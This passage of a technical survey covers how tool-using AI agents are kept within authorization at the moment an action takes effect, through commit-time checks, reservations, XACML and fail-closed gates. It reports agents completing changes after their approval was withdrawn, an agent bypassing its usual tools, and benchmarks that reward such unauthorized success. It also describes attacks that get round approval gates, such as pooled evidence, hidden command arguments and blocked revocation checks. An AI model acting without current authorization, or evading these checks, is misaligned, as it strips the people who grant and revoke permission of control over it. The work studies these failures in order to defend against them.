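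VERA determines which agents lose authority but doesn't deliver the revocations, so it still depends on one of the channels above. Its rule also assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If a release requires approval from both the maintainer and a second reviewer, losing either should stop the release, even though the agent still has a path to the other.

An agent that keeps its authority might not be entitled to finish work it has started. Zhu and Wang require such work to be explicitly moved to another grant before it continues. The system must confirm that the other grant is current and sufficient on its own, then switch the work to it in a single step without changing or widening the remaining operation. The testing agent can continue the security team's scans, but it can finish the maintainer's test run only if the security team's grant also covers that run.

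## Joining the checks into one decision at the moment of effect

An agent with two sources of authority can pass all five checks even though neither source permits the action. The gate therefore can't proceed just because each check passes separately. All five must pass for the same approval and the same action, at the moment the action takes effect.

### True answers from different approvals

Santos-Grueiro calls the mixing of answers *evidence pooling* and illustrates it with a support ticket:

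1. An approver lets the agent change the ticket's status. This is approval 3, and the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
3. The approver gives approval 4 for version 8, then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live.

A gate that looks for a live approval finds approval 3. When it checks whether the facts behind the approval are current, it finds the record that came with approval 4, which correctly names version 8. Each check returns a correct result from a genuine record, but no live approval covers a change to version 8.

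The gate has confused two conditions. If $J$ is an approval with its supporting evidence and $s$ is one of the checks, they are

$$\forall s\;\exists J:\ J \text{ passes } s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists J\;\forall s:\ J \text{ passes } s.$$

The left-hand condition is met when each check has an approval that passes it, even if different checks rely on different approvals. Only the right-hand condition gives permission, and it requires a single approval that passes every check.

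The bug-fix release could fail in the same way. Suppose the maintainer approves one package, then approves a revised package that a reviewer has endorsed, then withdraws the second approval. A poorly designed gate could combine the still-valid approval of the old package with the endorsement of the new one.

Any component that gathers records check by check can cause pooling, even if no record is forged. So far pooling has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed. These prove a design flaw, but no one has yet documented the failure in a product.

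### The gap between check and use

Facts can also change after the gate has checked them but before the action that relies on the check. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in agents' work. They took 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and removed those about hidden instructions and those with only one tool call. In 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, an early step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step relied on it being unchanged. These 56 tasks are opportunities for failure rather than observed failures, since nobody attacked the agents in this count.

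They then tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring for risky pairs of tools** detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. The monitor knew only the tools' descriptions, not the request.
- **Fusing two tools into one** shortened the average gap between their calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

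Together, these defences reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8% and shortened the gap by 95%.

Agents that operate web browsers have the same problem. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that decides to click on part of a news page. An advertisement loads over that spot before the agent clicks, so the click opens the advertisement. They found such vulnerabilities across ten open-source browser agents. Their defence checks the page just before each action, which reduces the gap between checking and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't remove the gap, because browsers have no standard way for an agent to freeze a page.

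A shorter gap between the check and the action makes accidents less likely, but an attacker who controls the page can still try to time a change. Closing the gap requires an *atomic* operation, which combines the check and the action so that nothing can happen between them. A database can do this by locking a record, checking it, changing it and then releasing the lock.

### Commit-time authorization

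Santos-Grueiro addresses both problems with *commit-time authorization*. An effect may happen only if at least one complete justification is valid for that exact effect at the moment it becomes permanent. Each justification has five slots for evidence:

| Slot | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval or other permission | It is live, comes from a trusted issuer and names the whole effect |
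| Premise | Facts the approval assumed, such as a ticket's version | They match the current records |
| Dependency | Work that must finish first | It has finished |
| Binding | The action, its target and a fingerprint of its contents | The request matches them exactly |
| Eligibility | The agent's or branch's right to continue | Nobody has cancelled or replaced that path |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other three slots are optional. For effect $c$, current state $\sigma$ and policy $\Pi$, let $x=(\sigma,c)$. A justification $J$ is valid if

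$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Valid}_\Pi(x,J) \equiv{}& \text{Shape}_\Pi(J)\land\text{Trusted}_\Pi(J)\land\text{Coherent}(J)\\
&\land\text{Live}_\sigma(g_J,c)\land\text{Current}_\sigma(P_J)\land\text{Ready}_\sigma(O_J)\\
&\land\text{Bound}(b_J,c)\land\text{Eligible}_\sigma(e_J).
\end{aligned}$$

The last five terms test the five slots in order. *Shape* means that every required slot is filled exactly once, and *Trusted* means that each piece of evidence has a valid signature from an issuer the policy trusts for that slot.

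The *coherent* test prevents the pooling of evidence from different justifications. Each service signs its evidence together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and all the identifiers must match. In the ticket example, approval 3's justification fails because it refers to version 7, and approval 4's fails because its grant is revoked. Evidence mixed from the two passes every other test but fails this one because the identifiers differ.

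The rule also avoids unnecessary refusals. If two people have each approved the same release and one of them withdraws, a complete justification remains. A company that requires both approvals has to put them in one justification, for instance by adding a slot for the reviewer.

### How CommitGate decides

CommitGate is Santos-Grueiro's implementation, a program that sits in front of the sink. The agent can pass along the identifiers of possible justifications but can't create or edit the evidence. CommitGate then works through these steps:

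1. It takes the first justification and checks that every required slot is filled. If one is empty, it notes this and moves on to the next justification.
2. It checks the signatures and looks up the current state of each fact.
3. It applies the validity formula. If the justification fails, CommitGate tries the next.
4. When one passes, CommitGate sends the effect to the sink, which confirms the authority again in the same operation that makes the change.
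5. If none passes, CommitGate refuses, and reports whether any justification lacked required evidence.

The result of step 3 is provisional, because someone could revoke the approval before the request reaches the sink. Santos-Grueiro tested this with three small services for browser, ticket and branch changes, using 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized cases. With no protection, all 12 unauthorized changes went through. Rechecking the resource just before the change still let nine through. When the sink made the full check as part of the change, it blocked all 12 unauthorized changes and allowed all 12 authorized ones.

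A sink that performed the full check without CommitGate was equally safe. CommitGate adds a single evaluator that services with different policies can share, and it explains what evidence was missing. It is also necessary for safety when a sink can't do the whole check itself.

### Where the five predicates fit

The five predicates and the five slots divide the problem differently. The table below matches them as closely as their definitions allow.

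| Predicate | Slot | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Origin authorization | Grant | Tracing any chain of delegation before a service issues the grant |
| Taint acceptability | None by default | The policy must add a premise or a slot for the data's label or endorsement |
| Credential validity | Grant or premise | The sink must still authenticate the caller |
| Policy currency | Grant | The grant's issuer must apply the rules now in force |
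| Revocation status | Grant and eligibility | Both the permission and the path to the effect can be withdrawn |
| No equivalent | Dependency | Required work, such as a test or a review, must have finished |
| No equivalent | Binding | The request must be exactly what the principal approved |

Missing dependency and binding are the two slots without an equivalent. A missing dependency is easier to handle because a policy can require the test or review before release. Binding needs a separate check because none of the five predicates would detect that the agent had swapped the package.

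### Approvals that never covered the action

Binding accounts for most of the failures in Santos-Grueiro's seventeen security advisories, including the twelve in which nothing had changed since the approval. Some examples:

| Product | What the user or operator approved | What ran | Change in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The command on the screen | A different program | No |
| OpenClaw | A command on one machine | The command on another machine | No |
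| Cursor | The command on the screen | The command with hidden arguments | No |
| Claude Code | A plugin at one fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | No |
| OpenClaw | Running a script | The script with new contents | Yes |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | Another folder that a link had since come to point to | Yes |

The different program ran because OpenClaw removed extra spaces from the text that identified an approval but kept them when running the command, as OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) explains. A program whose name ended in a space could therefore run in place of the one the approver saw. The problem in the second row occurred because the approval didn't record which machine it was for, according to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026).

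The rewritten script resembles the altered one that Goose ran, since the command stayed the same while the file it ran changed. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw's initial fix tied approvals to the contents of shell scripts and a few other kinds of script. A review the next day found that scripts run with Bun and Deno were still unprotected, and a complete fix followed the day after that.

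The vendors classed four of the five failures that involved a change as TOCTOU problems, and none of the other twelve. In fourteen cases, the fix checks something that commit-time authorization always requires. In the other three, the policy would have to declare the relevant fact, such as the script's contents. The set is weak evidence of how common these flaws are, because thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro assigned the categories.

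Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured how much matching the action and checking the authority each contribute. Shu took 10,302 actions proposed by agents and used a separate program to change the circumstances after approval, which left 4,403 of them without valid authorization.

| What the sink checks | Invalid actions that went through |
|---|---|
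| Nothing after the original approval | 100% |
| Only that the action is the same | 60.5% |
| Only that the state and authority are the same | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

None of the four blocked a valid action. The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Shu's program generated, but they confirm that neither check can replace the other.

### When another service holds the approval

A sink can lock its own records but not another company's, or even another department's. If an approval service grants permission and a ticket service makes the change, the approver may withdraw permission while the ticket service is writing. Santos-Grueiro handles this with the single-use reservation:

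1. CommitGate selects a complete justification.
2. The approval service confirms that the justification is still valid and issues a reservation. It names the grant, the policy version, the exact effect, the resource's version, an expiry time and a random number for single use.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation, marks the number as used and makes the change, all in one operation.

Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler methods in 300 requests from five models, and each method gave the same result every time:

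| Situation | Check only the ticket's version | Recheck both services, then write | Use a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approval ends before the recheck | Wrongly allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Approval ends after the recheck | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Refused |
| Another valid approval exists | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In these tests, every withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. A later withdrawal doesn't cancel it, so the limit of $\tau+2\epsilon$ seconds on the age of the facts (the reservation's lifetime plus twice the possible clock error) also limits how long withdrawn permission can still be used. If the approval service issued a 30-second reservation for the bug-fix release and the maintainer withdrew permission ten seconds later, the release could still go out up to 20 seconds after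 the withdrawal, or 22 seconds if each clock could be wrong by a second. The system also checks dependencies and eligibility only when it issues the reservation. Immediate revocation would require either a way to cancel reservations or a final step involving both services.

A very short reservation may expire before the agent can use it. On a desktop computer where sixteen workers shared one client program, the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, so almost no 100-millisecond reservations succeeded. On cloud machines, where each worker had its own client program, about 96% succeeded.

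A longer reservation doesn't help when agents compete for the same object. Of sixteen simultaneous attempts to change one ticket, only one succeeded. That change moved the ticket to a new version, which made the other fifteen reservations out of date.

CommitGate added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. The complete path, including the reservation and the change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

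### What agents do when permission changes

A gate would matter less if agents noticed changes in permission and stopped. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks in which an agent read information, prepared a change and then made it. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the program simulating the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the version of the test, the agent received no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or could use a tool to check the current status.

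The table shows how often each model completed the task without authorization with no gate in place. Each count is out of 36 runs unless the table gives another total. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
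| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Carelessness doesn't explain all of the high numbers without a signal, because the agent's tools couldn't reveal the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by reading again, but Gemma still went ahead in 13 and GPT in eight.

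A notice helped every model, but only if it arrived before the model requested the change. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions after a notice, Qwen had already requested the change together with the preparation. The status tool helped GPT, which nearly always used it, much more than it helped models that rarely used it. The study ran each task once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

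With the full check at the sink, no unauthorized change took effect. The test's design guaranteed this, because the sink and the scoring program used the same rule. The sink also did not refuse any authorized changes in the undisturbed runs, which is a more informative result.

Santos-Grueiro also gave the models real bug fixes to edit, test and publish through the OpenHands coding agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each received four production releases whose approval disappeared without a signal. When the publishing service checked only the repository's version, it published all 12 releases, all of which passed their tests. It published none to production when it also checked the approval, and in most cases the agent then published to a staging server that had its own approval.

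An agent can invalidate its own approval. In a test with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, people approved two changes to a ticket at version 7. All five models sent both changes together. The first moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain still applied the second change in every case without the sink's check, but the check stopped it in every case when it was used.

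### Benchmarks that reward unauthorized success

A standard benchmark may not reveal any of this. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks and scores them by comparing the final database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order) and added an approval that could be revoked. In one condition, the revocation came just before the agent's first change.

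Without protection, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet completed all three tasks after the grant was revoked. The official scorer gave every run full credit because it compares only databases and can't distinguish authorized changes from unauthorized ones. When the grant was checked at the moment of change, no unauthorized changes happened, but those runs lost their credit for success.

Three tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the scoring method causes it. A developer comparing agents or safeguards by this score alone would choose the version that ignored the revocation. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorization alongside task success.

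### Carrying security facts to the sink

The sink can only check the information that reaches it, and a request may pass through several components on the way. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that a policy gateway approves for a merchant identified by a short name. The adapter that should translate this name into the merchant's account number is faulty and substitutes an attacker's account. If the system issues the final permit after this step, the permit matches the attacker's account and the sink accepts the payment.

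CONTINUITY gives each component a contract, $C_i=(A_i,G_i,P_i,M_i)$. The contract specifies what the component may assume about its input ($A_i$), what it guarantees about its output ($G_i$), which fields it must preserve ($P_i$) and which changes it may make ($M_i$). In the payment example, the adapter may translate the merchant's name only with a signed record from a trusted directory that gives both the name and the account.

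The chain starts with a signed grant that limits the whole task. Data from an untrusted source can influence a protected field only with a signed *typed release*, which ties one value to one field and one task. A release might let an invoice amount between 1 and 20,000 cents fill the payment field. CONTINUITY therefore covers taint, which commit-time authorization leaves to the policy.

A verifier checks the whole chain and issues a single-use permit for the exact action. Just before the effect, the sink checks the permit again, including the caller, the intended sink, the action, the policy version, revocation, expiry and whether anyone has used the permit already.

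Zheng and Yang prove that an effect can't occur without a valid chain of evidence if seven conditions hold: an authentic starting grant, compatible contracts, no unexplained change to a protected field, no growth in authority, an exact match with the action, a fresh check at the sink, and no path around it.

CONTINUITY allowed no harmful effects in 2,560 test attacks and completed all 700 harmless tasks. The best incomplete arrangement combined a policy gateway with a permit for the exact action but didn't check what happened between them, and 65.6% of attacks against it succeeded. The full process typically added a delay of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding the network and any model. Zheng and Yang wrote both the attacks and the defence, and no language model took part, so the results show that the program follows its specification, not how often real attacks would succeed.

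Shu ran a different design on the same attacks, and it let 25% through, although it had blocked every invalid action in Shu's own test. The attacks that got through exploited facts that Shu's check didn't represent, such as how a component had transformed a value. Shu also tested a reimplementation of a commit-time design, which let 44.5% through. Santos-Grueiro responds that this version used a different policy and sink, and that the attacks test properties beyond commit-time authorization.

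Santos-Grueiro also ran the unmodified CONTINUITY code on cases like the ticket example and found that each design stops something the other allows. CONTINUITY accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8. It refused a permit after the underlying grant was revoked, whereas a reservation in Santos-Grueiro's design remains usable until it expires.

### A list for the final check

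Koch's *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* offers a shorter list for engineering teams. Immediately before a merge, a deployment or the manufacture of a circuit board, the system should recheck the following in one atomic step:

- the fingerprint of the artifact
- the fingerprint of the policy
- the approver's authority and whether anyone has revoked it
- whether a single-use approval is still unused
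- the permitted action and resources
- any remaining conditions on sending the request, which Koch calls the *dispatch guard*

The three designs overlap on the essentials and differ elsewhere:

| Fact | Santos-Grueiro | Zheng and Yang | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Checked at the sink | Checked at the sink | Checked at the sink |
| Revocation | Checked at the sink, or when issuing a reservation | Checked at the sink | Checked at the sink |
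| Version of the object to be changed | Checked if the policy declares it | Not checked in the ticket test | Only the artifact's fingerprint is on the list |
| Influence of untrusted data | Only if the policy declares it | Checked before the permit | Not on the list |
| Single use | With a reservation or a single-use grant | Always | For single-use approvals |

Koch adds two rules about evidence. A source can establish only the kinds of fact that its profile allows, so a program that runs tests can't certify that a person approved the release. A passing result also can't cancel a failing one for the same claim. The second rule is compatible with Santos-Grueiro's rule that one valid justification is enough. Two people may each be entitled to approve a release on their own, but conflicting test results mean the team doesn't yet know whether the code works.

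Koch also separates permission to act from the result. A system may authorize a deployment that then fails, or a connection may time out and leave the outcome unknown. The record should therefore state whether the action was permitted, whether it ran, what happened and whether the result was acceptable. The design has a reference implementation with tests but no evidence from production use.

### What the guarantee depends on

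Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that every effect under commit-time authorization has a complete and valid justification. The proof depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

Every protected effect has to pass through the sink, because an agent may bypass its usual tools, as the one in the PocketOS deletion did. When Zheng and Yang left one path unguarded in their tests, 24 of 128 types of attack succeeded again, even though every check on the normal path still worked.

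The final check and the change also have to happen as a single atomic step, which is difficult when an outside company runs the service. In the GitHub pilot of *Matoi* (2026), a system that rechecks an agent's authorization as circumstances change, the check happens just before the request is sent to GitHub. Withdrawing authorization after that can't recall the request, and the pilot set no limit on how long GitHub might take to act. Unless the outside service offers a suitable conditional operation or accepts reservations, a small gap remains between the check and the change.

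The checks work only if the services that supply evidence report it accurately. If an approval service pairs approval 3 with version 8 by mistake, or reuses an identifier, the coherence check will pass for a change that nobody approved. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the component that looks up current facts falsely reported that everything was up to date. CommitGate's first check passed in all three services, and each service then made an unauthorized change.

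The policy must also name every fact that matters. If the bug-fix policy doesn't require a reviewer's endorsement, the gate will publish tainted code without breaking any of its rules. But requiring irrelevant facts causes needless refusals. In one test, Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter that increased whenever anything in the service changed, and the gate refused all nine harmless actions. When the approvals depended only on facts about the action itself, the gate allowed all nine and still stopped all six actions that had lost their authorization.

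## When a check returns unknown instead of false

A gate can check the right approval at the right moment and still get no answer. Suppose the bug-fix agent is ready to publish, and the gate queries the approval service to check whether the maintainer's permission still stands. The condition is false if the service reports that the maintainer withdrew permission at half past twelve, and unknown if the service doesn't respond.

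A check returns *false* when evidence shows that the condition fails, and *unknown* when the evidence is missing, late or contradictory. The agent may not publish in either case, but the right next step differs. After a false answer, the agent needs a new grant or a different plan, and repeating the check is pointless until something changes. After an unknown answer, the release may still be legitimate, and repeating the check a few seconds later may settle it. If the log records both as "denied", a security team can't tell an outage from an attempted violation.

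When records conflict, a condition is unknown only if the gate has no sound way to choose between them. If one server has a record from noon showing an active grant and another has a signed withdrawal from 12:30, the withdrawal is later, so the grant is no longer active.

### Combining answers that include unknowns

The mathematician Stephen Kleene developed a logic with three values that suits this problem. If false ranks below unknown and unknown below true, the combined answer to the five checks is the lowest of them:

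$$v_{\text{gate}} = \min(v_{\text{origin}}, v_{\text{taint}}, v_{\text{credential}}, v_{\text{policy}}, v_{\text{revocation}}).$$

Here are three sets of answers for the bug-fix release:

| Situation | Origin | Taint | Credential | Policy | Revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every service answers and every condition holds | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| The approval service is unreachable | True | True | True | True | Unknown | Unknown |
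| The approval service is unreachable, and nobody has endorsed the copied code | True | False | True | True | Unknown | False |

We can see why by replacing the unknown value with true and then with false. In the second row, the result changes, so it depends on the missing answer. In the third row, the result is false both times, so the gate can refuse without waiting for the approval service. A gate can therefore stop checking at the first false answer, but it should continue after an unknown answer because a later check may return false and decide the result.

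When more than one approval could justify the release, the gate takes the lowest value within each approval and then the highest value across approvals, where false is lowest, unknown is in the middle, and true is highest. This prevents the gate from combining evidence from separate approvals to justify the release. One complete approval is enough even if another is unknown. If one approval fails and another is unknown, the result is unknown, so a final refusal would be premature.

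Kleene's logic sometimes returns "unknown" when the answer is settled. Suppose one rule allows tests during a code freeze and another allows them outside a freeze. If the gate can't determine whether a freeze is in force, both rules return "unknown" and so does their combination, even though tests are allowed either way. This error delays work needlessly but never permits an unauthorized action.

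### How XACML treats missing facts

The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is a standard for writing access policies, published by the standards body OASIS. Version 3.0 has four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. *NotApplicable* means that no policy covers the request. *Indeterminate* means that the deciding component couldn't evaluate the policy, for example because a fact was missing, the network failed or a rule contained an error. When a rule applies only if several conditions match, XACML combines their results as Kleene's "and" does.

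When a rule can't be evaluated, XACML also records what it could have decided. *Indeterminate{D}* means the rule could have denied the request but not permitted it, *Indeterminate{P}* means it could have permitted the request but not denied it, and *Indeterminate{DP}* covers rules or policies that could have done either. Suppose one rule permits maintainers to publish and another denies publication after a withdrawal. If the withdrawal record is unavailable, the second rule can be Indeterminate{D}.

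The final decision then depends on which *combining algorithm* the policy uses:

| Algorithm | One Permit and one Indeterminate{D} | One Permit and one Indeterminate{P} | One Deny and one Indeterminate{P} | Only an Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Permit | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
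| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Permit | Deny | Permit |

Deny-overrides fits a continuation gate best because it is the only one of the four that doesn't permit the release while the withdrawal rule is unresolved. Deny-unless-permit is less strict than it sounds, because a single Permit decides the result no matter how many other rules the system couldn't evaluate.

The enforcing component must then handle the Indeterminate result. OASIS defines a *deny-biased* component, which refuses access unless the result is an explicit Permit, and a *permit-biased* one, which allows access unless the result is an explicit Deny. The standard doesn't define how the basic type responds to Indeterminate, so a company that uses it has to choose.

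A missing fact does not always produce an Indeterminate result. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty list, and a match against an empty list is false. A rule that denies publication if a withdrawal exists would then not apply, and the rule for maintainers would permit the release. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the credit record is unavailable, the person gets access, and some people may be able to hide their own record.

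A policy author can prevent this by marking the attribute as one that must be present, so that the check returns Indeterminate when it is missing. The author can also reverse the rule so that it permits publication only if a recent record shows an active grant.

XACML also lets the deciding component list the missing attributes, so that the enforcing component can supply them and resubmit the request. The deciding component must not list an attribute that the original request supplied, which stops the exchange from continuing forever. It may withhold the list, since an attacker could use it to learn how to gain access.

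ITU's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) keeps the extended Indeterminate values and both kinds of biased enforcement, and OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor, still evaluates conditions as True, False or Indeterminate. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal definition of XACML 3.0 because they considered the standard's English prose open to misinterpretation, so implementers need to test these cases carefully.

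### Proven facts, assumptions and everything else

A gate can only mark a fact as missing if someone has told it to look for that fact. Fernandez (2026), in *Reconstructive Authority Model*, tries to make the remaining ignorance explicit. The model, called RAM, describes what a gate knows at time $t$ as a *coverage envelope*:

$$\mathcal{E}(t) = \big(S_p(t),\ \mathcal{H}(t),\ \delta(t)\big).$$

$S_p$ contains the proven facts, $\mathcal{H}$ contains the assumptions the designers have declared, and $\delta$ is everything else that affects whether the action is valid. For the bug-fix release, the proven facts might include the package's fingerprint and the token's expiry time. A declared assumption might be that the personnel database is no more than a day out of date. $\delta$ could include a fault in the fix that another team has found but not yet reported.

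A function $F$ takes the envelope and the requested class of action, $\alpha$, and returns one of four results:

| Result | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | The evidence supports the whole request | Proceed |
| $\alpha' \subsetneq \alpha$ | The evidence supports only part of it | Proceed with that part |
| False | A required condition fails | Halt |
| $\bot$ | The evidence is too incomplete to support any part | Halt, or try to obtain the evidence |

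The main addition to three-valued logic is the narrower result, which allows a more limited action than the one being checked. For example, if the approval service is unreachable, the evidence might still support installing the fix on a test server.

Fernandez illustrates RAM with an agent authorized to transfer $10,000. Before the transfer, the user's location changes, a parallel session shows unusual behaviour, and an alert suggests that a legal restriction may apply. A system that only compares what is proven now with what was proven at approval could miss the last two and send the money. RAM requires stable behaviour and regulatory compliance, and it returns $\bot$ because it can't establish either.

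Fernandez then compared three approaches in a simulation of 100,000 steps at each level of coverage, the share of relevant facts that a system can prove. *Attestation* uses cryptographic proof that the recorded facts are authentic. The *oracle-extended* version adds signed facts from outside sources. At 10% coverage, the results were:

| Approach | Executed actions that were invalid | Invalid actions halted | Valid actions halted |
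|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 42.3% | 14.5% | 5.3% |
| Oracle-extended | 39.3% | 29.3% | 11.1% |
| RAM | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Even at full coverage, 23.3% of the actions the first two approaches executed were invalid, because both treated an undefined value as safe. This part of the result supports keeping unknown separate from true.

RAM's perfect score is much weaker evidence about real systems. Fernandez acknowledges that RAM eliminates invalid actions "by construction", and that its function covered exactly the facts that determined whether an action was valid. RAM also halted no valid actions (the zero in the last column), although a gate that can prove only a tenth of the relevant facts, and halts whenever a required one is missing, should halt many. This suggests that RAM had information in the simulation that a real gate would lack.

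The model also can't detect a problem that its designers never considered. The simulated world has five kinds of fact, including "emergent factors" that are not always observable, but the published code for $F$ checks only the other four. If the gate proceeds on a declared assumption that is wrong, the action can be invalid. Fernandez holds that $\delta$ is never empty, so a gate that made no assumptions would never proceed. The envelope is therefore most useful as a design exercise in which a team writes down the facts each action depends on and which of them the team is assuming.

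If a required fact can never be observed, RAM halts every time. Fernandez considers this useful because it shows that the system lacks the instruments its own rules require. The company should then add the instruments or deliberately relax the rule, instead of overriding each halt.

### How three agent designs handle missing facts

Zhu and Wang's protocol for agents that modify themselves treats unknown as a separate state. If evidence is missing, records conflict or an agent's ancestry is incomplete, the result is "indeterminate", or the new version stays in quarantine, where it can't cause protected effects. Waiting never turns either state into permission. The protocol stays safe however long the evidence takes, but it can't guarantee that the agent will ever start.

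*Faramesh* defines three decisions: PERMIT, DEFER and DENY. DEFER suspends an action until something changes, such as a person approving it. The approval becomes part of the system's state, and the gate then evaluates the action again rather than releasing it directly, so any rule changes made in the meantime apply.

The paper is inconsistent about which decision a missing fact should produce. One passage allows DENY or DEFER when context is missing or a check times out, while later passages require DENY after a timeout and treat every evaluation failure as a denial. If the network fails, the configuration determines whether the result is DENY or DEFER. In 200 tests of timeouts and emergency stops, every action ended in DENY or DEFER. Both decisions are safe, but in the same outage, one system that follows the paper could end the task while another pauses it.

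*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against an agent's signed list of permissions. It refuses a call if the policy is missing or the authorization service is unavailable. The specification includes an ESCALATE decision for calls that need approval, but the reference version doesn't implement it, so an unknown result becomes a denial with a reason code.

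In the published algorithm, a rule blocks a call when its condition evaluates to true, but the algorithm has no separate step for a condition that the system can't evaluate. This could create the same gap as XACML's empty lists. The system closes it by specifying which fields each request must contain and refusing incomplete requests, but this doesn't help when a request lacks a field that the policy's author didn't think to require.

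In a public contest, people tried to trick an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Of 2,419 denials, 173 happened because a request was incomplete or malformed, and 150 of those were at the hardest level. Uchibeke considers this consistent with attackers deliberately sending bad input, though the logs don't establish intent. If the system had allowed requests it couldn't evaluate, attackers could have bypassed the check by sending malformed ones.

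| Question | Zhu and Wang | *Faramesh* | Uchibeke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a separate result for unknown? | Yes | DEFER can serve as one | Only a reason code |
| What can resolve it? | Authenticated current evidence | A change in policy or state, then a new evaluation | A new, complete request |
| Can an operator choose to fail open? | No | No | Yes, during development or migration, with a log entry |

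### What browsers learned from failing open

Web browsers provide the best-known example of failing open. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuing authority can revoke, for instance after someone steals the site's private key. Browsers used to ask the authority whether a certificate had been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The authorities' servers were sometimes slow or unavailable, and some networks blocked the requests, so most browsers accepted the certificate if no answer arrived, a practice called *soft-fail*.

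Soft-fail often fails under attack, because using a stolen certificate usually requires intercepting the victim's connection, and an attacker who can do that can often block the OCSP request too. In 2009, security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that an attacker could also send back an unsigned "try later" message, which browsers treated as no answer. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Google's Chrome browser stopped making most of these checks by default that year.

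Browsers generally chose to obtain revocation information in advance rather than reject every certificate whose status they couldn't check, because an outage at one authority would then have made many websites unreachable. Chrome downloads a list of selected revocations, and in 2025 Firefox adopted CRLite, a compressed record that covers far more revocations. Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, so a stolen certificate expires sooner. Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, closed its OCSP service in August 2025 and has introduced certificates that last about six days. Industry rules will limit most public website certificates to 47 days by 2029.

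The same attack would work on a gate that publishes when the approval service doesn't respond. Someone who wanted the bug fix released after the withdrawal would only have to block the gate's connection to that service. An agent with permission to change network settings could also cause the outage, by accident or under an attacker's influence. Receiving revocations in advance makes unknown results rarer, but the gate still needs a safe response when its copy of the revocations is out of date.

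### What it costs to fail closed every time

Refusing every action after an unknown answer also has a price, which grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and the gate consults five services before each one. If each service answers 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.999^{5 \times 50} = 1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 0.22.$$

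About 22% of tasks would stop although nobody had withdrawn permission or broken a rule. The share depends heavily on how many answers the gate needs:

| Arrangement | Answers needed | Tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Five services before each of 50 steps | 250 | 22.1% |
| One service that answers all five questions together | 50 | 4.9% |
| Five services at each of three phase boundaries | 15 | 1.5% |
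| Five services before each of 50 steps, each 99.99% available | 250 | 2.5% |

Treating failures as independent is pessimistic here. A service with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If each of the five services has all its downtime in a single outage, only about 1.2% of one-hour tasks would overlap with an outage. Those interruptions would last much longer, though, and an outage that affected all the services at once would stop every agent in the company.

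An interruption can do harm, for example by leaving the 40 servers on two different versions. Frequent false alarms also give operators a reason to turn the gate off or set it to fail open.

### Retries, grace periods and temporary failures

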